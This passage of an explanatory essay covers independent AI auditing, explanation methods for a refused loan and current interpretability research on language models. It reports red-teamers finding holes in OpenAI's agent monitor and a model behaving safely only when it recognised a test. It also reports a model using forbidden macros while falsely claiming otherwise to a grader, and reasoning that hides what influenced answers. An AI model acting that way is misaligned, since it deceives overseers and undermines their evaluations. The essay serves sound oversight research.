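Auditors inside a company can also see things that aren't in a download, such as incident reports, internal test results and how the safeguards around a model work. Someone who downloads DeepSeek V4 can't learn from its weights whether its developer ignored a warning from its own staff.

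### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do something similar. The first result, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, is that METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, now has six people at Anthropic. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

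Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms of METR's access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Excluding the architecture could hinder white-box work, because a model's internal activity is harder to interpret without knowing how the model is built.

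Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. METR is the only organisation at the top level and has the most freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit at the lowest level, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic set out four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The conditions are sensible, but SecureBio's current arrangement does not meet the last one.

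METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research and development (5 November). It is hard to tell how much the new access contributed, because METR was already reviewing Anthropic's reports. Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

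At OpenAI, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. METR reported on 22 October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. People outside the company could not have found these by downloading a model, because the monitoring system is separate from the model. But testing one system for three weeks is much narrower access than a permanent place inside the company.

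### Who chooses the auditors

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison weakens Anthropic's case, because large banks get whole teams of examiners and "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the oversight people had been asking for. Both could be right, since six people can find serious faults without knowing whether they have found most of them.

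A more basic weakness of the analogy is that a bank's examiners work for a public authority, which the bank cannot dismiss, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement. Reuters reports concern among experts that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. It also reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though one of its sources said Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

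In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent evaluations. Legislators could instead make audits compulsory, the approach associated with Illinois's SB 315, so that they don't depend on a company's goodwill. The law would still need to specify who appoints and pays the auditors, what they can see and publish, and what happens if they find a serious fault. If a company could hire a friendly auditor and keep the report secret, compulsory audits would produce the misplaced trust that O'Neill warned about.

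### The case for leaving the choice to nobody

Supporters of openness have a strong reply, which is that anyone can inspect published weights without being invited. A university department that the company dislikes can study the model, and so can a newspaper or a foreign government. Kapoor and colleagues add that people in the groups most exposed to a technology's harms have often noticed problems that its developers missed. A company that picks six experts will probably leave out some of the people who would ask the most awkward questions.

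Developers also regularly retire closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers then cannot repeat earlier experiments on them. A closed model's safety filter can also block legitimate work, such as a study that uses the model to simulate abusive speech. Open-weight models avoid both problems. Their release is permanent, which worries AISI, but it also means that no company can take the model away from a researcher, a hospital or a country that depends on it.

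Open release affects who controls a model's behaviour as well as who can inspect it. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not do for all its users. Kapoor and colleagues argue that as people come to rely on such models for information, those decisions should reflect more than one company's views. Open weights let others change the model's behaviour. If people adapt their copies in different ways, this may also prevent one fault from affecting a whole economy. However, Tse and colleagues warn that many applications built on the same few open models could inherit the same flaws.

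Open release does less to spread power at the top of the industry. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it will reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing. They estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about \$6 million at early-2024 prices, which few volunteers could have afforded. People can change a model they download, but a large company still decides whether to publish the next one.

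This is a good argument for openness, but it does not show that a particular model deserves trust. Someone might reasonably prefer a flawed model that nobody can withdraw to a better one that a single company controls. But that choice is not made by the people whom others harm using the open model, or by those affected by a closed company's decisions.

Developers can combine the two routes by letting auditors test a model before releasing it publicly, but only if they accept that the auditors may advise against release. The table covers each route on its own.

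| | Public release of the weights | Access for chosen auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can check** | Anyone with the skills and hardware, including critics whom the developer would never invite | People whom the developer accepts or a law appoints |
| **What they can check** | The weights, plus the data and pipeline if the developer publishes them, but not the company's internal conduct | Potentially the model, its training, its safeguards and internal incidents, except for whatever the agreement excludes |
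| **Who bears the risk** | Possible victims of misuse, and users whose copies have faults that nobody repairs | Everyone who relies on auditors who may miss a fault or be unable to report it, and users who could lose access to the model |
| **What can be reversed** | The developer can stop distributing the model but cannot recall copies or restore safeguards that others remove | The developer can change, restrict or withdraw the model, and can also end the auditors' access unless a contract or law prevents it |

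## What counts as an explanation of a model

An auditor with full access to a bank's lending model could rule out backdoors and still not know why the model turned a customer down. The House of Lords committee wanted a "full and satisfactory explanation" before anyone deployed such a system. Whether that demand is reasonable depends on what "explanation" means, and people use the word in several different ways.

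### Five questions about one refused loan

Suppose Anna applies for a loan. She missed a credit-card payment last year and has been in her job for eight months. The bank's model, a neural network, rejects her application. People could reasonably ask five questions about this.

| Kind of explanation | An answer in Anna's case | Who mainly wants it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for one decision** | Her missed payment and her short time in the job counted against her | Anna, to see whether the bank has its facts right and whether to contest the refusal |
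| **A counterfactual (what would have changed the decision)** | Without the missed payment, the model would have approved the loan | Anna, to decide what to do before she applies again |
| **A general account of the model's behaviour** | It refuses most people who have recently missed a payment and changed jobs | The bank's managers and its regulator, to see whom the model favours |
| **An account of its internal mechanism** | Which calculations inside the network respond to late payments, and how they lead to a refusal | Developers and researchers, to find and repair faults |
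| **A justification of its use** | Why the bank chose this model, how it tested it for errors and discrimination, and who is responsible for it | Regulators and the public, to judge whether the bank should be using it |

The bank may be able to answer only some of these questions. For example, it could justify the model with excellent test results without knowing why the model refused Anna.

*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020), guidance from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, lists six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. Only the rationale is directly about why a system made a particular decision. Much of the rest involves showing that an organisation designed and ran its system properly, which a bank can do for a model that nobody understands. Under the guidance, organisations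 should also make the reasoning behind a decision clear, so documenting their procedures would not be enough.

Anna may also want to know why she is not creditworthy, which no explanation of the model can tell her. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this question from the question of why the system denied someone credit. A model can predict well from facts that only correlate with the real causes. If past customers with short job histories often failed to repay, Anna's eight months in her job may be a reason for the refusal, but another year there would not necessarily make her more likely to repay.

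Counterfactuals avoid this confusion because they are clearly about the model, but there are usually many of them, and the bank chooses which to mention. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells an applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller request. This is true, but it leaves out the most important fact, which is that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man. Honest banks have a reason to be vague too, since an exact counterfactual can reveal the threshold they use.

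### Faithful, complete and comprehensible

People want an explanation to be *faithful* (it matches the process that produced the output), *complete* (it covers everything that mattered) and *comprehensible* to the person who receives it. Each is fairly easy to achieve alone, but achieving one makes the others harder to achieve.

A printout of every number the network calculated for Anna would be faithful and complete. But Sheh and Monteath note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) that such an explanation is incomprehensible for all but the most trivial problems. If the bank instead tells Anna that the missed payment counted against her, she will understand at once. That explanation may be faithful, but it is incomplete if her job history also mattered.

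The worst explanation for Anna is one that is easy to understand but false. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a lender cites "employment stability" although its model does not use it. Anna might then stay in a job she dislikes to improve her chances. She could not tell the reason was false, because false reasons can be as plausible as true ones. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can also make people trust a wrong output, as when a doctor follows flawed advice because the stated reasons fit what the doctor already believed.

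Many explanation tools are *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate method constructs the explanation afterwards, often just by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. Sheh and Monteath point out that users may be unable to tell such an explanation from one drawn from the decision process itself. They think this hardly matters when someone asks a service robot why it took a surprising route, since a plausible story may be all the person needs. But investigators and people who check legal compliance need the true reason. An explanation of why a loan was refused surely needs to give the true reason too.

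People can relax the demand for completeness more often than any other. The developers of LIME, a popular post-hoc tool, conceded that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful without describing the whole model. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, quotes them and compares the ideal of a perfect explanation to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire it depicts, and that later generations find useless. A good map leaves most things out, and Anna's explanation can too, provided it omits nothing that would change what she does next.

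### How much a short explanation must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states this conflict mathematically. A model is a function $f$ that assigns an output to every possible input. An explanation is a function $g$ that approximates $f$ and is simple enough for people to interpret. For Anna's bank, $g$ might be a page of rules for predicting what the network will decide.

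Rao measures simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity of $g$, written $K(g)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $g$. The error of $g$ is either its average disagreement with $f$ over the inputs people expect or its largest disagreement on any input.

The central theorem concerns an explanation that is significantly simpler than the model, so that

$$K(g) < K(f) - c,$$

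where $c$ is a constant that depends only on the type of computer. There must then be at least one input $x$ for which $g(x) \neq f(x)$. The proof is short. If the page of rules agreed with the network on every possible application, the program for the rules would also compute the network's decisions. The network's shortest program could therefore be no longer than the rules' program, which contradicts the assumption that the rules are simpler.

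This means that a regulator can accidentally demand the impossible. Let $\kappa_f(\delta)$ be the lowest complexity at which any explanation of $f$ keeps its error down to $\delta$. A rule that allows a complexity of at most $k$ and an error of at most $\delta$ is impossible to meet if

$$k < \kappa_f(\delta).$$

Suppose the shortest set of rules that agrees with the network on 99% of applications takes 50,000 bits. If the regulator requires 99% agreement in at most 20,000 bits, or about a page of text, no explanation can meet the requirement. The bank would have to replace the network with a simpler model.

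The theorem guarantees only that an explanation will disagree with the model at least once, and that disagreement might concern an applicant who is 200 years old. The theorem does not rule out a page of rules that matches the model for every real customer, which would be an excellent explanation.

Rao goes further and claims that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret and negligible error. The proof does not establish this in general, because it relies on a minimum error equal to the smallest possible gap between a right output and a wrong one. If a model can only output "approve" or "refuse", that minimum is one wrong decision, though perhaps for just one improbable applicant. The minimum falls to zero when the output is a probability of default, because a wrong probability can be arbitrarily close to the right one.

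Kolmogorov complexity is also an imperfect measure of what people can understand. A short program can compute a file's hash, yet nobody can predict the hash by looking at the file. Rao acknowledges that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, and leaves the search for measures closer to human thinking to future research.

The largest gap is that the definition of an explanation covers only a general account of the model's behaviour. The sentence "without the missed payment, the model would have approved the loan" does not approximate the network, but it can be exactly true and may be all Anna needs. Rao allows for this by recommending requirements for each purpose, which would state which cases an explanation has to cover, how much error it may contain and what form it should take. The mathematics is therefore a good argument against demanding a "full" explanation of a complex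 model, but not against demanding an answer to a particular question.

### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Lenders can answer Anna's request for reasons with *feature attribution*, which scores how much each fact about her contributed to the decision. A popular tool called SHAP bases these scores on *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard in many applications.

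If $N$ is the set of the model's $n$ inputs, the Shapley value of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of inputs in it. $v(S)$ is the model's output when the inputs in $S$ have Anna's values and all the others have *baseline* values, such as those of a typical or ideal applicant. The quantity in square brackets is the change in output when input $j$ also switches to Anna's value.

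*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a simpler way to read the formula. The procedure starts with the baseline applicant, switches the inputs to Anna's values one at a time in random order, and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

Much of the appeal comes from a theorem that no other formula satisfies four reasonable conditions:

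- The scores add up to the difference between Anna's result and the baseline result.
- An input that never changes the output scores zero.
- Inputs that play identical roles get identical scores.
- If one model's output is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

A formula can meet all four and still leave out what Anna most wants to know. For example, two banks might look at only two facts, whether an applicant has missed a payment and whether she has a short job history. Bank A refuses her only if both are true (logical AND), while Bank B refuses her if either is true (logical OR). The baseline is an applicant with neither problem, whom both banks approve. In the table, 1 means refusal and 0 means approval.

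| Facts switched from the baseline to Anna's | Bank A (AND) | Bank B (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 1 |
| Short job history only | 0 | 1 |
| Both (Anna's actual application) | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs, each of the two possible orders counts for half. The Shapley value of the missed payment is

$$\text{Bank A: } \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = 0.5$$

$$\text{Bank B: } \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.5$$

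The fact that comes second in the order causes the refusal at Bank A, and the fact that comes first causes it at Bank B. Each fact is equally likely to come first or second, so the short job history also scores 0.5 at both banks.

Both banks therefore give Anna the same explanation, that her two problems were equally to blame. But if the missed payment disappeared from her record, Bank A would approve her and Bank B would still refuse. Any formula whose scores add up to 1 and that treats interchangeable facts equally would also give each problem a score of 0.5.

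The scores don't show whether each fact was *necessary* or *sufficient* for the refusal. Bank A needed both facts to refuse, while either was enough at Bank B. Watson and colleagues' method looks for the smallest groups of facts sufficient for a decision. It would identify the pair at Bank A and each fact separately at Bank B, which is much more useful to Anna. However, the number of groups grows quickly. A model with 20 yes-or-no inputs has more than a million, and Watson and colleagues claim only that their approach is feasible for a moderate number.

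### When attribution is no better than guessing

Real models usually have inputs, such as income, that can take many values. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result for such models in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. The result covers every attribution method whose scores add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats inputs separately when the model only adds their effects. These methods include the common tools SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

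Suppose Anna wants to work out from her scores whether a slightly higher income would help. Call her *sensitivity* the chance that she correctly concludes it would help when it would, and her *specificity* the chance that she correctly concludes it would not when it would not. Both are guaranteed minimums that have to hold for every model the bank might be using. The theorem says that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1.$$

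Anna could match this by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for each.

A model with a single input shows why. If the model gives Anna a 30% chance of approval based on her income, and gives the average applicant 50%, her income scores −0.2. The adding-up condition alone determines that score. It measures how Anna compares with other people, some with very different incomes, and doesn't show how her chance of approval would change if she earned €200 more. The proof uses the same idea, that a sufficiently flexible model can combine any score with any behaviour near Anna's income by behaving differently at other incomes.

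The theorem assumes that the bank's type of model is flexible enough to do this, as reasonably sized neural networks are, and that at least some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes Anna is considering. It does not apply to linear models, in which each input always has the same effect per unit. The yes-or-no example of the two banks illustrates the problem but is not an instance of the theorem.

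Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and other methods on trained networks, since a method with no guarantee for every possible model might still work on the ones banks actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, some of tables and some of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing, both at finding whether to raise or lower an input and at finding whether the model was sensitive to it. Methods that concentrate on the model's behaviour near the case in question sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on images.

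People have used attribution to make this kind of inference. In one study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' measured survival. The requirements may have had no effect, but a value close to zero does not establish that.

The bank can answer Anna's question more simply by running her application again without the missed payment, then with €200 more income, and seeing what the model decides. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated testing once someone has said exactly what they want to know. The answers are necessarily faithful because they come from the model itself, but they do not explain what happens inside it.

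### Why attribution methods disagree

Attribution scores also depend on choices that the person reading them may never hear about, such as whom an applicant is compared with. If Bank A compares Anna with a customer who also missed a payment but has a long job history, her missed payment scores 0 and her short job history scores 1. Comparing her with an ideal applicant gives different scores, and neither set is wrong.

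Software also differs in how it fills in the facts it has not yet switched to Anna's. Some versions draw each fact independently, while others pick values that usually accompany the facts already in place. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that the second kind can give credit to unimportant inputs. Suppose a model looks only at missed payments, and people with short job histories tend to miss more of them. Job history can then get a score even though the model never uses it, so a lender could cite employment stability in good faith.

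A high score also does not prove that an input mattered. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes-or-no inputs from four up, there are models in which an irrelevant input has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Exact Shapley values take a long time to compute when there are many inputs, so tools often estimate them from random samples. Martens and colleagues point out that running such an estimate twice can produce different lists of important facts about the same applicant.

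Watson and colleagues mention a proliferation of mutually incompatible versions of the Shapley method, which is itself only one of several ways to explain a model. Researchers who know what each version measures can manage this. It is more worrying when a bank picks the method, because the bank can then, to some extent, pick the reasons it gives Anna.

### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed avoiding these problems by using models that people can read, such as scorecards, short lists of rules and small decision trees. She reasoned that nobody would need the black box if a separate explanation matched it perfectly, and that people cannot be sure when an imperfect explanation is misleading them.

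Bank A's AND rule is a model of this kind. It gives Anna her reasons and her counterfactual, and it also describes the model's general behaviour and its full mechanism. The only explanation missing is the justification, since the bank still has to defend refusing people on those grounds.

Rudin argued that on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, a carefully built readable model is often as accurate as a black box. She was answering the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. One of her examples was a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

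Later evidence mostly supports her. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel et al., 2025) compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning models on twenty tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable ones were generalised additive models, which fit a curve for each input and add up the results. Black boxes may still predict better on some datasets, and even a small advantage might be worth a lot to a bank that makes millions of loans. SCHUFA's move from 250 criteria to twelve shows that a large credit bureau is willing to rely on a simple score, but not that the new score predicts as well as the old one.

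Readable models also become unreadable if they grow too large. The LIME paper "Why Should I Trust You?", which Demichelis also quotes on this point, argues that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of inputs contributed, even if they can inspect each weight.

This is one reason Rudin's argument does not carry over to language models. A scorecard stays short because it adds up points for each input. With twelve criteria and ten levels for each, it needs 120 entries, whereas a table with a separate entry for every combination would need a trillion. Giving each word a fixed number of points would not work for language, because adding "never" to "I have missed a payment" reverses its meaning. Nobody has built a scorecard that can summarise a contract or hold a conversation, so people who want a language model's abilities have to study the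 network that training produced.

A bank can still keep the two jobs apart by having a language model read Anna's bank statements and fill in the fields of a readable scorecard, then using the scorecard to make the decision. If the language model recorded a missed payment that never happened, nobody might be able to explain why, but Anna could see the entry and prove it wrong.

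## How much of a large language model can be explained today

If a language model misreads Anna's bank statements, she can prove the entry wrong, but the bank will still want to know why the model made the mistake. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz suggested that researchers could already explain such mistakes. It told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box issue and so ensured the integrity of open-source models, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false.

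The claim is still false in 2026, though researchers can explain much more than they could then. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its AI is doing. The teams' two main sources of evidence are the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes before it answers.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, which its many layers then update. These numbers are the model's *activations*. Many of them come from *neurons*, units that each combine their inputs into a single number. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that a typical neuron performs many seemingly unrelated functions, rather than responding only to one concept such as late payments or job histories. Researchers think this happens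 partly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons, which is called *superposition*.

A toy model with two neurons can represent three concepts, for example "debt" as (1, 0), "rabbit" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "Texas" as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron alone can't distinguish "rabbit" from "Texas", because its value is −0.5 for both. The two numbers together identify the concept, provided the model doesn't need several concepts at once. A real model has thousands of numbers to combine in this way.

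### Sparse autoencoders and their disappointing tests

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that tries to undo this packing. It approximates a list of activations $h$ as a sum of learned patterns, called *features*:

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m.$$

Each $d_i$ is the pattern for one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. There are usually far more features than neurons, but only a few are active at a time. In a common version, training minimises

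$$\Bigl\|h - \sum_i f_i d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers do not tell the network which concepts to look for. They label each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, so a label such as "late payments" is their interpretation.

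Sparse autoencoders became very popular because they find many features with sensible labels, but it is less clear that the model uses these features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data whose true features they knew, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may differ from a language model's activations in ways that matter, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to test against.

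In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of message absent from training. The autoencoders did worse than *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of activations that researchers fit to labelled examples, here of harmful and harmless messages. Probes also required little compute, and the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

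*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) also found that simple methods did about as well as sparse autoencoders at finding misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, although the autoencoders had at first looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results repeatedly misled the researchers, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a good method to compare with.

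These tests arguably favoured the probes, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. But a bank that wants to know whether its model is responding to an applicant's sex should probably start with a probe.

### How researchers traced one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) describes a method for tracing those links, which Lindsey and colleagues applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. They trained a *replacement model*, in which 30 million features approximate what the original's neurons do. For a given input, they drew an *attribution graph*, in which each point is an active feature and each arrow shows how one feature affects another. They removed the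 parts that made little difference and grouped features with similar meanings.

One of their inputs was the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or it could have worked out the state first. The graph contains these steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital.
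3. These and the Texas features together make "Austin" the likely next word.

It also contains evidence of a shortcut that works alongside these steps, so both guesses about the model were partly right.

The graph describes the replacement model, which might work differently from Claude itself, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing activations in Claude. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that were not capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

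The last test is the most convincing. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, yet the researchers could make the model give a different answer, chosen in advance, by changing that hidden step. Feature attribution would have scored "Dallas" and "capital" as important without revealing the step between them.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even those captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

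The method itself causes some of the gaps. The replacement model never matches the original exactly, so each graph includes *error nodes* that stand for the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. The method also copies the original model's *attention patterns*, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them.

A missing feature can be hard to interpret. In about half the rhyming couplets Claude wrote, the researchers found features for the rhyming word before Claude had started the second line, which suggests that it had planned the ending. In the rest, Claude may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right feature.

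### Words a model has ready but has not written

Anthropic's newer technique, the *Jacobian lens*, looks for words that a model is disposed to say at some point, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a tiny change in its activations $h_\ell$ would change the activations of the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

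$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}.$$

Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ translates them into roughly the form they would have at the last layer. The model's own final step then turns them into a ranked list of words.

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about an old painting while concentrating on 3² − 2. The model wrote only the sentence, but the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, which partly explains how the model did the calculation.

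To test whether such words have any effect, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category and then name it. In one example, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered. When they swapped the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

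Researchers split fuller representations of each concept into the part that the lens can express and the remainder. Exchanging only the lens part worked in 59% of trials, while exchanging only the remainder worked in 5%. The lens part largely determined what the model could report, although it accounted for just 6% to 7% of the variation in these representations.

The lens captures only a small part of the model's activity, at most 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. So if the model at Anna's bank misreads a date while parsing a statement, the lens might show nothing useful. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

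"Global workspace" names a theory of consciousness in neuroscience, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains that the results do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. The more relevant finding for an auditor is that the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways it had not before, so its good behaviour in those tests had depended partly on its treating them as tests.

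### Using one model to describe another

A ranked list of single words is still hard to interpret, so some researchers have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a pair of models. One writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activations. The finished pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation. (Kantamneni had also led the sceptical work on sparse autoencoders.)

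Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

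In another test, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions indicated that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and was relying on its own result. An attribution graph supported this account.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found a more worrying case from training. The model had been told not to use macros (stored sequences of commands) in a task, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

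The descriptions are not reliably true. Researchers can check a description's claims about the text the model was reading, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share were false. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also reports that this share does not fall with more training. The false claims are usually related to the subject of the text. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage did not mention. The team therefore trusts broad themes more than details, and gives more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text.

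A claim that the model suspected a test is harder to check, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The team instead checked whether such claims were more common when suspicion was more likely. They appeared more often for safety tests than for real conversations, and less often after the team made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real on average, but a single description could still be wrong.

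*Activation oracles* are models that answer a user's questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues report in *Activation Oracles* (2025) that their oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing tests. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle can fail to report a concept that a simple probe finds in the same activations. If an oracle tells an auditor that a concept is absent, the oracle may therefore have missed it.

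Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, note that the oracles' answers come without any measure of confidence. They compared five ways to estimate confidence by having four oracles look for a secret word that researchers had trained into a model. When the auditor could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. Auditors often can't make such a list, since they may not know what kind of secret they are looking for.

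All these descriptions are post-hoc explanations. A bank manager could easily read one, but it is written by another language model that nobody can fully explain, and it can be fluent but wrong, just as a stated reason for refusing a loan can be. The descriptions are most useful as leads for someone who can check them by other means.

### Whether models disclose what influenced them

Many current models write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought* before they answer. Anyone who can see it can read it without special tools. It looks like the explanation the House of Lords committee wanted from AI systems, but it is a good explanation only if it is faithful.

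In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

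Hints are an unusual influence, and a model may not need to write much about a hint to use it in answering a hard question, so the experiment does not show that most reasoning is unfaithful. But if Anna's bank sent her the chain of thought to explain why it refused her, the text could easily leave out the fact that made the difference.

Newer models show similar gaps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 hidden instructions indicating that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward did appear in the descriptions of its activations. When the researchers changed the reward to a penalty in those descriptions and altered the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. Its behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording of the instructions, so the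 example shows that such gaps can occur but not how common they are.

### GPT-6 Astra and its shorter reasoning

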